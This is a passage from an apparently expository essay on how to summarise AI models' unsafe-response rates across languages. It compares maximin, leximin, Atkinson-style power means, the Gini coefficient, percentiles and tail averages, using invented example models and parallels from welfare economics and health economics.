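Convexity also supports a different argument for maximin, meant for utilitarians who are unsure how much weight each language deserves. Let $w_i$ be the weight of language $i$, with all the weights adding up to one. If the available models form a convex set, a standard minimax theorem gives

$$\min_{\text{models}}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i r_i \;=\; \max_{w}\ \min_{\text{models}}\ \sum_i w_i r_i .$$

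On the left, the developer picks a model, and then an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst. The opponent puts all the weight on the model's worst language, so the developer's best choice is the maximin model. On the right, the opponent picks the weights first, and the developer then picks the model with the lowest weighted mean. Because the two sides are equal, Choudhury and Deshpande describe maximin as the robust utilitarian choice when the importance of each language is unknown or may change after release.

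The equality can fail when the list of models is short. Suppose there are two languages and three models, with rates of 1% and 9%, 9% and 1%, and 6% and 6%. Maximin picks the third model, so the left side is 6%. But one of the first two models has a weighted mean of 5% or less whatever the weights, so the right side is 5% and no utilitarian would choose the third model.

The equality does hold for A, B and C, where both sides are 3.5%. B has the lowest weighted mean whenever languages 8 to 10 together receive more than 42% of the weight and language 10 receives more than 12.5%. With equal weights, languages 8 to 10 together receive 30% and language 10 receives 10%.

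Full maximin is appropriate only if a single language might deserve all the weight. Someone who is unsure about the weights can consider a narrower range. If each language's weight must lie between 8% and 12%, the highest possible weighted means are 3.4% for A, 3.5% for B and about 3.2% for C, so C is the cautious choice. If the weights can range from 5% to 20%, the highest means are 5.0%, 3.5% and 4.6%, so the cautious choice is B. Choudhury and Deshpande allow for such restrictions, and *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation* (Mongin and Pivato, 2021) extends maximin to a more general "min-of-means" rule.

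### Breaking ties with leximin

Maximin violates the improvement condition, a defect that even its supporters want to repair. For example, it ranks model A equal to a model with an unsafe-response rate of 21% in all ten languages. Both have a worst rate of 21%, but A is far better in nine languages.

Leximin solves the problem by comparing the second-worst rates if the worst are equal, then the third-worst if those are equal too, and so on. Here the second-worst rates are 1% and 21%, so leximin prefers A. It would also prefer a variant of model C with 4% in language 8 instead of 7%. The worst and second-worst rates of both versions are 7%, but the third-worst is 7% for C and 4% for the variant.

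Choudhury and Deshpande recommend leximin to anyone who wants to follow Rawls, but it is less clear whether Rawls would have agreed. He did propose leximin's tie-break for cases that need a more specific principle. But *A Theory of Justice* also treats the least advantaged as a group, and *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) argues that Rawls meant to give priority to the total or average benefit of that group, which includes more people than the very worst off.

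Measured rates rarely tie exactly, so a tiny difference can decide the outcome. On one web-search task that Choudhury and Deshpande discuss, maximin selects the older model mBERT because its lowest score is 64.5 and a rival's is 64.4. Worst scores are also noisy, and a difference this small may well be due to chance.

They therefore advise researchers to examine languages with unusually high or low results, and to leave out a language if its test is unreliable. Excluding a language can matter more than the choice of rule. Without language 10, model A has a rate of 1% in every remaining language and wins by both the mean and maximin. Testers should set the criteria for exclusion before they see the results. Otherwise, they could remove a bad worst-language score by declaring the test unreliable.

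### Harsanyi's defence of the mean

The economist John Harsanyi, who used a version of the veil of ignorance before Rawls, thought it supported using the mean. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, begins with a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a crash, so maximin requires the New Yorker to stay, however safe the flight and however good the job. Maximin would also forbid crossing a street, since that too carries some risk of death.

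Harsanyi imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. The difference principle would require the doctor to treat the cancer patient, who is worse off, though the drug would add only a few months to that patient's life. In another of his examples, the principle would require paying for an enormously expensive treatment that slightly helped the worst-off person, even if many others lost their chance of higher education as a result.

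Suppose, similarly, that one model has an unsafe-response rate of 3.5% in one language and zero in nine others, while another model has a rate of 3.4% in all ten. Maximin picks the second model. For every 1,000 harmful requests in each language, this choice prevents one unsafe response in the first language but adds 306 across the other nine.

Harsanyi held that a person chooses morally between two societies when they choose as if they had the same chance, $1/n$, of being any of the $n$ people in them. A rational person would then choose the society with the higher expected utility, which here equals its average utility. Rawls refused to assign probabilities in the original position, but Harsanyi replied that maximin does so implicitly, because it amounts to acting as if one were nearly certain to end up worst off.

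This reasoning seems to favour model C for the ten languages, but it does not quite support the per-language mean. The person behind the veil is equally likely to be any *person*, so a language with more speakers should count for more. Harsanyi also averages utilities, which need not be proportional to unsafe-response rates. If the harm to a language's speakers grew with the square of the rate, a 7% rate would be 49 times as bad as a 1% rate, and model B would have the lowest average harm. The mean of the rates is right only if each additional harmful answer does about the same amount of damage.

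### Replies from Rawls and the prioritarians

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, wrote that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things". The plane journey is an objection only to maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. A New Yorker who flies to Chicago takes a risk for their own benefit, whereas the low rates in nine of model A's languages do not benefit people who speak only the tenth. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls also accepted that maximin is a poor guide to most uncertain choices, and defended it for a special case where the stakes are very high and people cannot estimate the probabilities.

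Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, likewise argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about morality and that neither made a technical mistake in decision theory. On this reading, Rawls's model reflects autonomy and reciprocity between people, and Harsanyi's reflects impersonality. Better mathematics would not settle which of these ideals should govern the choice of a language model.

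This defence does not answer the example of the doctor's two patients, where one patient's loss is the other's gain. Rawls replied that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", which did not apply to how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi called this reply "singularly inept" and argued that a government faces the same dilemma when it divides medical resources among hundreds of thousands of people. Rawls's best answer to the counterexample may also mean that the principle does not cover Choudhury and Deshpande's case, because choosing one of three models seems closer to the doctor's decision than to the design of a society.

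Prioritarians offer a reply that doesn't depend on scale. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but not infinitely more. (Choudhury and Deshpande use "prioritarian" as another word for Rawlsian, but most prioritarians reject absolute priority for the worst off.) A prioritarian can let the doctor save the healthier patient and still choose B over A.

Someone can prefer B for reasons of fairness without accepting maximin, because the weights needed are modest. Going from A to B lowers the rate in language 10 by 17.5 points and raises the other nine by a total of 22.5, so B is better if a point in language 10 counts for at least 1.3 times as much as a point elsewhere. Going from C to B lowers three rates by a total of 10.5 points and raises seven by a total of 17.5, so the ratio needed is about 1.7. In the case with 3.5% in one language and zero in nine, however,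 the ratio would have to be 306.

### Fair models do not add up to a fair society

Rawls meant the difference principle for what he called the basic structure of society, which the Prindle Institute (2026) lists as the constitution, the courts, property, the economy and the family. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, disputes that many fair algorithms will add up to a fair society, as those who apply the principle to one algorithm at a time may hope.

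For example, one company might run a health chatbot and another a homework chatbot, both for speakers of the same two languages. Each company has to choose between two models.

| Product | Even model: both languages | Uneven model: language 1 | Uneven model: language 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health chatbot | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Homework chatbot | 5% | 6% | 1% |

Under maximin, both companies choose the even model, because its 5% rate is lower than the uneven model's worst rate of 6%. If speakers of each language send 100 harmful requests to each chatbot, each group receives ten harmful answers. Each group would have received seven if both companies had chosen the uneven model. Each company's choice protected the worst-served language, but together the two choices left speakers of both languages worse off. Choosing the model with the lowest mean for each product avoids this problem, because it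 also gives the lowest total.

If the same language is worst under every option for every product, separate maximin choices also give that language the lowest possible total. Franke's objection therefore has less force for a language that every product serves badly. It is strongest where the weakest language varies between models, as it did among the widely used languages in Anthropic's February card.

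*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, agrees that applying the principle locally is not enough, and suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may do more for justice. Such policies could reduce inequality between speakers of different languages, but a developer would still have to choose which model to release.

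## How does an Atkinson-style score penalise unequal safety?

Prioritarians want to give the worst-served language extra weight, but only a limited amount, and a score based on that view has to specify how much. In 1970 the British economist Anthony Atkinson published a formula for measuring income inequality that sets the extra weight with a single number, ε (epsilon), called inequality aversion. Applied to languages, the formula gives the ordinary mean when ε is zero and approaches maximin as ε grows.

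### The equally distributed equivalent

Suppose a model's safe-response rate is 100% in one language and 50% in another, so the mean is 75%. Someone who dislikes inequality might prefer 72% in both languages to this split, but prefer the split to 65% in both. This person would consider some shared rate between 65% and 72% exactly as good as the split. Atkinson called this rate the equally distributed equivalent.

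To calculate it, let $s_i$ be the safe-response rate in language $i$. Atkinson assumed that each rate has a value $u(s_i)$, and that the goodness of the whole list is the sum of these values:

$$u(s) = \frac{s^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}\ \text{ for } \varepsilon \neq 1, \qquad u(s) = \ln s\ \text{ for } \varepsilon = 1.$$

When ε is above zero, this function flattens out as $s$ rises, so a further point of safety adds less value where the rate is already high. The equally distributed equivalent $e$ is the rate for which $L \times u(e)$ equals the sum of the actual values. Solving for $e$ gives

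$$e = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,1-\varepsilon} + s_2^{\,1-\varepsilon} + \dots + s_L^{\,1-\varepsilon}}{L}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

This is a power mean with exponent $1-\varepsilon$. As Alkire and Foster (2010) explain in *Designing the Inequality-Adjusted Human Development Index (HDI)*, one raises every value to a power, takes the ordinary average, and then undoes the power to return to the original scale. The formula would divide by zero at ε = 1, but as ε approaches 1 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $L$-th root of the product of the $L$ rates.

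For the rates of 100% and 50%, the equivalent is 75% at ε = 0, 70.7% at ε = 1 and 66.7% at ε = 2. As ε grows without limit, the equivalent falls towards the minimum rate, 50%. ε also sets the weight of a small improvement, which is proportional to $1/s^{\varepsilon}$ for a language with rate $s$. A point in the 50% language therefore counts twice as much as a point in the 100% language at ε = 1, and four times as much at ε = 2.

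Atkinson's index of inequality is the share of the mean that inequality costs:

$$\text{Atkinson index} = 1 - \frac{e}{\text{mean}}.$$

In the example, the index is 5.7% at ε = 1, because 70.7 is 5.7% less than the mean of 75. Alkire and Foster describe the index as the share of average achievement lost to inequality, compared with a society that could transfer achievements between people without loss. Developers can't transfer safe responses from English to Swahili, so for languages it is better to read the index as the fraction of the mean safe-response rate that someone with a given ε would give up to have the same rate in every language.

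When ε is positive and no rate is zero, the equally distributed equivalent meets all three conditions from the first section, including the strong form of the transfer principle.

### The United Nations' working example

The best-known index built on Atkinson's formula is the inequality-adjusted version of the Human Development Index, published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The standard index combines life expectancy, schooling and national income into one score between 0 and 1 for each country. It uses national averages, so a country where half the population never went to school can score the same as one where everybody had a few years of schooling.

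To calculate a second version of the index, the Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index, UNDP estimates how unequally each of the three components is spread over the population, then multiplies each component by one minus its Atkinson index. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set ε to 1, so the adjustment replaces ordinary means with geometric means. In the notes' worked example, Nepal's education score falls from 0.534 to 0.320, and its overall score falls from 0.622 to 0.437, a loss of 29.7%. In the report's country table (UNDP, 2025), even Iceland, which ranks first, falls from 0.972 to 0.923, a loss of 5.0%.

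Alkire and Foster, who proposed the method, favoured ε = 1 partly because the resulting geometric mean keeps countries in the same order when every country's value on one component is multiplied by the same factor. Similarly, if harder prompts in language 1 cut every model's safe-response rate there by a tenth of its value, the ranking of models by geometric mean does not change. A ranking by ordinary mean or by worst language might.

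### Why ε = 1 hardly affects the three models

Given this precedent, ε = 1 seems a natural choice for safety scores too. The table shows the three invented models' scores at ε = 1 and several other values, calculated from their safe-response rates.

| Inequality aversion | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 (mean) | 97.00% | 96.50% | 97.20% |
| ε = 1 (geometric mean) | 96.79% | 96.50% | 97.16% |
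| ε = 2 | 96.56% | 96.50% | 97.12% |
| ε = 3 | 96.29% | 96.50% | 97.08% |
| ε = 17 | 89.99% | 96.50% | 96.46% |
| ε → ∞ (worst language) | 79.00% | 96.50% | 93.00% |

At ε = 1, the models rank C, A, B, as they do by the mean. The inequality penalty lowers model A's score by only about 0.2%, despite its failures in language 10. A falls below B when ε reaches about 2.2, but C stays above B until ε reaches about 16, a value that would be absurd in other settings. In the earlier case of 100% and 50%, a point in the weaker language would then count as much as 65,536 points in the stronger one.

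The formula depends on the ratios between rates, and safe-response rates near 100% differ little in proportion. Model A's rates of 99% and 79% mean that 1% and 21% of its answers are harmful, but 99 is only 1.25 times 79. At ε = 1, a point in language 10 therefore counts 1.25 times as much as a point elsewhere, and less than that as the rates converge. B needs a weight of 1.3 to beat A. To beat C, it needs about 1.7, but 99 is only 1.06 times 93.

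When the rates are fairly close together, a simple approximation shows the size of the penalty:

$$e \approx \text{mean} - \varepsilon \times \frac{\text{variance}}{2 \times \text{mean}}.$$

Model A's standard deviation is 6 points, so its variance is 36. At ε = 1, the penalty is roughly the variance divided by twice the mean of 97, which is 36/194, or 0.19 points. Dividing by such a high mean makes almost any spread look small.

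The same ε matters much more when rates are in the middle of the scale. In the South Asian test by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, Cohere Command A had a slightly higher average than GPT-4o Mini but a much larger spread between languages. The approximation gives Command A about 57.5% and GPT-4o Mini about 58.2%, so ε = 1 is enough to reverse their order. UNDP's adjustments are also large, because people's incomes and years of schooling can differ many times over.

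### Counting failures instead of successes

If two languages have safe-response rates of 99% and 79%, their unsafe-response rates are 1% and 21%. The higher safe rate is only about 1.25 times the lower one, while the higher unsafe rate is 21 times the lower one. A formula that responds to ratios will therefore give very different results if it uses unsafe-response rates instead of safe-response rates.

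The same formula can't be used for unsafe-response rates. Their geometric mean is 1.4% for model A, 3.5% for B and 1.8% for C. Since lower is now better, A comes first, although it is the most unequal of the three. This happens because a geometric mean is pulled towards the low numbers in a list, which are the bad results among safe-response rates but the good ones among unsafe-response rates. A tester who put unsafe-response rates into a standard Atkinson calculator would reward models for concentrating their failures in one language.

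For harms, the exponent has to be greater than 1, so that high numbers pull the average up:

$$\text{penalised unsafe-response rate} = \left(\frac{r_1^{\,p} + r_2^{\,p} + \dots + r_L^{\,p}}{L}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p > 1.$$

With $p = 2$, the score is the square root of the average squared rate. Model A's squared rates are nine ones and 441, which average 45, and the square root of 45 is 6.7. The scores are 6.7% for A, 3.5% for B and 3.9% for C, so B ranks best. B overtakes A when $p$ is about 1.15 and C when $p$ is about 1.6.

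With $p = 2$, the score also equals the square root of the squared mean plus the variance. For A that is $\sqrt{3^2 + 6^2}$, or 6.7. The variance is still 36, but it is now large relative to the mean, which is 3 instead of 97. A point in language 10 counts 21 times as much as a point in a language where A fails 1% of the time, compared with 1.25 times as much on the safe-response scale at ε = 1.

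The score with $p = 2$ is still far from maximin. In the earlier example, maximin ranked a model with 3.4% in all ten languages above one with 3.5% in one language and zero in the other nine. With $p = 2$, their scores are 3.4% and 1.1%, so the second model ranks well ahead.

Readers therefore learn very little from being told that a score uses "moderate inequality aversion". For these three models, every ε from 0 to 16 gives the same winner when the score is computed from successes, but computing it from failures changes the winner.

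I think the failure scale is the better starting point for harmful requests. Atkinson's formula compares rates by their ratio, so the result depends on what zero means. On the failure scale, zero means that the model gave no harmful answers, and 2% means twice as many harmful answers as 1%. On the success scale, zero means that it answered every harmful request harmfully, and the formula treats 99% and 79% as similar because both are far from zero. Few people would judge a released model against that baseline. The choice of $p = 2$ has no comparable justification. It fits the assumption, mentioned in connection with Harsanyi, that the harm to a language's speakers grows with the square of the failure rate, but a developer would need a reason to believe that.

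### The same problem in health economics

Health economists faced this difficulty long before AI evaluators did, because many health measures also have an upper limit. They can describe a country's vaccination programme by the share of children who are vaccinated, which they call an attainment, or the share who are not, which they call a shortfall.

Clarke, Gerdtham and colleagues (2002), in *On the measurement of relative and absolute income-related health inequality*, compared Sweden and Australia using a questionnaire that scores health on eight scales. They calculated the concentration index, which measures how far good health is concentrated among richer people, then recalculated it after converting the scores to measure ill health. This reversed the countries' inequality ranking on two of the eight scales. The ranking stayed the same when they used a version of the index based on absolute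 differences instead of proportions.

In an invented example, one model has unsafe-response rates of 2% and 4% in two languages, and another has 20% and 30%. The first model is more unequal by the ratio of unsafe-response rates (2 against 1.5), but less unequal by the ratio of safe-response rates (98/96, or 1.02, against 80/70, or 1.14). The difference is 2 percentage points for the first model and 10 for the second, whether safe or unsafe rates are used.

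In *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, Erreygers (2009) called the classical measures one-sided and derived two indicators that work for both attainment and shortfall. One is related to the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, and the other to the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean.

Lambert and Zheng (2011), in *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality*, set a weaker requirement, that a measure should rank two populations in the same order whether it is applied to attainment or to shortfall. They proved that no measure of relative inequality, the kind that depends only on proportions, can do this, and that includes the Atkinson index. Among measures that can be broken down by subgroup, only the variance meets the requirement.

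In slides for a talk with the same title, Lambert and Zheng (2010) also show that, within a broad class of absolute inequality measures, none can be both consistent and more sensitive to transfers among the badly off than among the well off. Many economists want a measure to have this sensitivity. The worst-off people have the lowest attainments but the largest shortfalls, so a formula that gives more weight to low numbers emphasises them when applied to attainments but not when applied to shortfalls. The misapplied geometric mean, which put model A first, is an extreme case of this.

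Bosmans (2016), in *Consistent Comparisons of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality*, offers a way out that suits safety scores well. The demand for consistency combines two conditions. One is that the ranking by attainments should agree with the ranking by shortfalls, which Bosmans considers compelling. The other is that both rankings should use an identical formula, which Bosmans considers too demanding. Without it, the restrictions disappear. A tester can choose a formula for unsafe-response rates, such as the power mean with $p = 2$, and define the safety score as 100% minus the result. The three models then score 93.3%, 96.5% and 96.1%, in the same order as before. Nobody has to apply the squaring formula to safe-response rates directly. (Economists have also built consistent measures with a single formula. D'Ambrosio, Chakravarty and Chattopadhyay (2016), in *On a Family of Achievement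 and Shortfall Inequality Indices*, include one that combines the values in Atkinson's manner.)

Countries' results cannot differ much when the average is close to 0% or 100%, so Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025), in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, measure inequality as a share of the maximum that the average allows. The trend in inequality can depend on the measure used. As average hepatitis-B vaccination coverage rose from almost zero to 90% between 1990 and 2012, inequality between countries fell steadily on a relative measure, rose and then fell on an absolute measure, and was stable and then fell on their own measure.

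For the ten invented languages, Permanyer and colleagues' approach uses the limit on the worst rate from the second section. With a mean of 3%, the most unequal result possible is 30% in one language and zero in the others, which gives a standard deviation of 9 points. Model A's standard deviation is 6 points, or 67% of that maximum. Model C's is about 33% of its own maximum. But a model with an unsafe-response rate of 0.5% in one language and zero in the other nine would score 100%, the same as a model that always responds unsafely in one language and never in the others. Permanyer and colleagues intend this, because in both cases inequality is as high as it can be at that average. The score is defensible as a measure of inequality but unsuitable for choosing a model.

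### What happens when a rate is zero

Atkinson's formula doesn't give a useful score if a language has a rate of zero and ε is 1 or more. At ε = 1, the formula multiplies the rates together, so a single zero makes the score zero, whatever the rates in the other languages. Above 1, the formula divides by zero, and its limiting value is again zero.

Some people have zero years of schooling, so UNDP adds one year to everybody's total before it calculates inequality. For incomes of zero or less, Alkire and Foster describe a procedure that substitutes a low positive value, such as the income of the person at the 2.5th percentile. They tested other replacements and found that the choice changed the ranking of countries.

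Replacing a zero with a small positive value can have a very large effect on a safety score. Suppose a model's safe-response rate is 99% in nine languages and zero in a tenth. At ε = 1, the model scores zero. If the tester replaces the zero with 0.1%, the model scores about 50%, and with 1% it scores about 63%. The 13-point difference between those two scores comes entirely from the tester's choice of replacement value.

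A similar choice arises even when no rate is zero. UNDP's main index measures life expectancy from 20 years rather than zero, because no country in the 20th century had a lower figure. A tester could likewise decide that a safe-response rate of 70% is as bad as no safety at all, and score each language by how many points it is above 70%. The geometric means of these scores are 25.8 points for model A, 26.5 for B and 27.1 for C, so A now falls below B at ε = 1. If the tester started from 80%, language 10 in model A would have a negative score and the formula would not work.

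A power mean of unsafe-response rates, with $p$ above 1, avoids the breakdown. Rates of zero are common, at least for strong models in widely used languages, and the formula counts them as zero harm.

### The gap and the Gini coefficient

None of the multilingual safety tests described so far uses Atkinson's formula. In their work on fairness in machine learning, Heidari and colleagues used welfare functions from the same family, but applied them to benefits for individual people. Researchers who study language models' general abilities have used other measures of inequality, mainly the gap and the Gini coefficient.

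The gap is the difference in score between the best-served and worst-served languages. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tests knowledge, not safety, using 500 questions of local interest in each of 31 languages, written separately for each language. It reports both the average score and the gap, and the table shows four of its 11 models.

| Model | Average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4 | 34.8 |
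| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 2.5 | 8.0 |

These models are old, but their results show the limits of both the average and the gap. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o have almost the same average, but their gaps differ by 14 points. Qwen2.5 72B Instruct has the smallest gap of all 11 models, yet it answered hardly anything correctly in any language. Hupkes and Bogoychev warn that a small gap can mean equally good results or equally bad ones.

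The Gini coefficient uses every language's score, not only the best and the worst. It is zero when all languages score the same and approaches one when only one language out of many scores above zero. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, proposed it for language technology and applied it to the languages of India. They worried that a rising average might only make "the rich richer", and they rejected the range and the standard deviation because both depend on the scale of measurement and are sensitive to outliers.

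They list six properties in the Gini coefficient's favour, including the "Robin Hood" property, which is the transfer principle. Two of the others are less attractive for safety. Scale invariance means that multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change the coefficient. This makes the Gini coefficient a relative measure, and Lambert and Zheng's result rules out relative measures. Model A's coefficient is 0.02 when calculated from safe-response rates and 0.60 when calculated from unsafe-response rates.

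Under the "rising tide" property, equality improves when every language's score rises by the same amount. This is reasonable for accuracy but perverse for unsafe-response rates, where higher is worse. If model A's unsafe-response rate rose by ten points in all ten languages, its Gini coefficient would fall from 0.60 to 0.14, indicating greater equality.

*GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to 6,671 languages and gave every untested language a score of zero. The coefficients for six tasks ranged from 0.992 to 0.9998, but these numbers mostly measure coverage. The task of finding names in text had results in 60 languages and a coefficient of 0.992, which would have been 0.991 even if all 60 results had been equally good. Machine translation also covered 60 languages but had a coefficient of 0.9987, so its results were very uneven even among the supported languages.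 With an Atkinson score at ε = 1, a single zero for an untested language would reduce the whole score to zero.

### The levelling-down objection

If a developer raised model A's unsafe-response rate to 21% in every language, the gap would disappear, and the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index would both fall to zero. Speakers of language 10 would be no safer, and everyone else would be in much more danger. Yet by a pure measure of inequality, this change would be an improvement. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, a name that comes from Derek Parfit. Rust and Søgaard make a version of it when they remark that a model which answers at random treats all languages equally.

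Some egalitarians accept that the levelled-down model is better in one respect, because nobody is worse off than anyone else, but say that it is far worse overall. On this view, equality is one value among several, and a measure of inequality was never meant to be the only basis for choosing a model. Khanuja and colleagues follow this approach by reporting the Gini coefficient alongside a measure of how much speakers benefit. To decide which language should receive the next batch of training examples, they add the rise in benefit to the fall in the coefficient.

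Prioritarians do not value equality in itself. They care about how badly off people are, not how they compare with others, so on their view levelling down is not better in any respect. Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent fits this view because levelling down cannot raise it at any value of ε. At ε = 1, for example, levelling model A down reduces its score from 96.8% to 79%. The Atkinson *index*, however, can improve under levelling down because it measures only the part lost to inequality.

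The gap between languages is also useful as a diagnostic tool. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in English and 79% in another language, its developer has evidence that better results are achievable and knows where to look for the problem. A developer who uses the gap only for diagnosis is unlikely to make English worse on purpose. But Khanuja and colleagues want the Gini coefficient to give developers an incentive, and a developer under pressure to report a smaller gap may prefer an easy change that makes results in the best languages slightly worse to a harder one that improves the weakest. GlobalBench avoids this by ranking submissions by how much they raise the total benefit, with some extra weight for small languages, rather than by how much they reduce inequality.

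Publishing both an average and a gap, as *MultiLoKo* does, protects readers from the worst mistakes but does not always let them rank models. Gemini 2.0 Flash has a higher average than Qwen2.5 72B but also a larger gap, so ranking the two requires deciding whether the average or the gap matters more.

Subtracting the gap between languages from the mean safe-response rate is risky, because the resulting score can rise when safety falls. Model A scores 97 − 20, or 77. Levelling every other language down to language 10's rate raises the score to 79 − 0, or 79.

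A combination that does work comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who multiplied the mean by one minus the Gini coefficient. For safety tests, this score equals the average you would get by repeatedly picking two languages at random, allowing the same one twice, and keeping the worse result. With ten languages, the worst gets 19% of the weight, the next worst 17%, and so on down to 1% for the best. Because every weight is positive, making a language worse can never improve the score.

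By this method the unsafe-response rates are 4.8% for model A, 3.5% for B and 4.1% for C. B has the lowest rate, and the margins are the same if the calculation starts from safe-response rates, because the weights depend only on the order of the languages. The method doesn't require a choice of ε, but its fixed weights still reflect a judgement about how much the worst-served language should count. Unlike Atkinson's method, it lacks subgroup consistency, a problem Alkire and Foster point out in a version of the human development index built on Sen's formula. A developer could improve the score for its African languages, leave all the others unchanged, and still see the overall score fall.

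## What do percentiles, tail averages and minimum standards add?

Sen's score gives some weight to every language, even the best-served one. Other summaries cover only the worst-served languages. Banks use percentiles and tail averages to measure the risk of large losses, and development economists measure poverty by how many people fall below a poverty line and by how far. Testers can apply the same methods to languages.

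### Percentiles

The 20th percentile of a list is the value with a fifth of the list at or below it. For ten safe-response rates, that is the rate in the second-worst language. Using this percentile prevents one faulty test from deciding the result, but it also leaves out the worst language even when its test was sound.

In the three-model example, the second-worst language has an unsafe-response rate of 1% for model A, 3.5% for B and 7% for C, so A ranks first by this percentile. C ranks first by the mean, and B ranks first by maximin. A would still rank first by this percentile if it answered every harmful request in language 10.

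The percentile also violates the transfer principle. Spreading A's failures evenly over languages 8, 9 and 10 would cut the worst rate from 21% to 7.7% but raise the second-worst from 1% to 7.7%, so A would look much less safe by the percentile. A developer could improve the score by doing the reverse and letting failures concentrate in the language that was already worst.

Value at risk, a percentile of possible losses that banks use, has the same problem. The 5% value at risk is the least a bank can lose in the worst 5% of cases, though people often describe it as the most, as Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001) point out in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*. They compare two portfolios worth 1,000 euros each. Both have a 5% value at risk of 100 euros, but one loses exactly 100 euros in all of the worst 5% of cases, while the other loses anything from 100 euros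 to an arbitrarily large sum.

### How many languages does a percentile need?

Percentiles work better when the list is long. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of machine-learning tests, includes one based on Amazon reviews. Each of its evaluation sets has at least 100,000 reviews, with 75 from each reviewer, which makes more than 1,300 reviewers. Researchers judge models on this test by their accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, as *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) explains, so about 130 reviewers get worse results than the published figure. With ten languages, at most one is below the 10th percentile.

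According to lecture notes from MIT, the $j$-th smallest of $n$ random values lies, on average, at the fraction $j/(n+1)$ of the distribution they came from. The worst of ten languages is therefore at about the 9th percentile, and the worst of seven at about the 12th. The 5th percentile is below both, so with this few languages it is in practice the same as the minimum.

Some software blends neighbouring values instead, which can make matters worse. Three common definitions give these results for the 10th percentile of ten languages, converted to unsafe-response rates:

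| Definition | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value with at least 10% of the list at or below it | 21% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Position $p(n+1)$, here 1.1 | 19% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Position $(n-1)p+1$, here 1.9 | 3% | 3.5% | 7% |

The top row follows the definition in *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026). The middle row uses the default given in *PERCENTILE*, a statistics software manual page from NIST, the US standards agency. The bottom row uses a formula from the teaching site Random Services. Model A has the worst result under two definitions and the best under the other. A tester who publishes a percentile over ten languages would have to say which formula the software used.

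Under the $p(n+1)$ rule, the 5th percentile is the worst score among 19 languages or the second-worst among 39. According to the documentation for Analyse-it, a statistics program, at least 39 observations are needed to estimate the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and 119 to put a 90% confidence interval around them. 119 is also the smallest sample with a 95% chance of including at least one observation below the 2.5th percentile. For the same chance of including a language below the 5th percentile, the sample must have at least 59 languages, and for the 10th, at least 29.

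These figures are a reasonable guide, although they treat languages as a random sample and testers choose them deliberately. With fewer than about 20 languages, a tester might as well name the worst one and give its rate. At about 40, the 5th percentile starts to differ from the minimum. At about 60, the number Neuwinger and colleagues tested, it leaves out the two worst languages.

Adding prompts does not help estimate percentiles or tail averages across languages, because it does not increase the number of languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), for example, analyses 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations, but in only ten languages. Counting speakers instead of languages doesn't help much either, since all speakers of a language share one measured rate.

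### Tail averages

A tail average, known in finance as expected shortfall or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean over only the worst-served share of languages. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe how to calculate it from a sample by sorting the results and averaging the worst share. For the worst three of ten languages, model A scores (21 + 1 + 1)/3, or 7.7%, while B scores 3.5% and C 7.0%. This average includes A's failures in language 10, so A drops from first place to last.

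The size of the tail is a choice, like ε in Atkinson's formula. It can range from one language, which gives maximin, to all ten, which gives the mean.

| Languages in the tail | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 | 21.0% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| Worst 2 | 11.0% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| Worst 3 | 7.7% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| Worst 5 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| Worst 8 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| All 10 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

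B is best until the tail includes eight languages, when C overtakes it. C beats A at every tail size, as it does under every rule that meets the three conditions from the first section.

Using a tail average can also be a way to be cautious about how much each language matters. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) defines CVaR as the highest weighted mean possible if no group's weight may exceed a set multiple of its normal weight. For ten languages, the average of the worst three is the highest weighted mean when no language can have more than a third of the weight. The average of the worst five corresponds to a limit of 20% and gives the same scores as the earlier example in which weights ranged from 5% to 20%.

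The tail average has a limitation too, because changes outside the tail do not affect it. Model C averages 7.0% on its worst three languages, and so would a model with a rate of 7% in all ten. Publishing the mean as well would show the difference.

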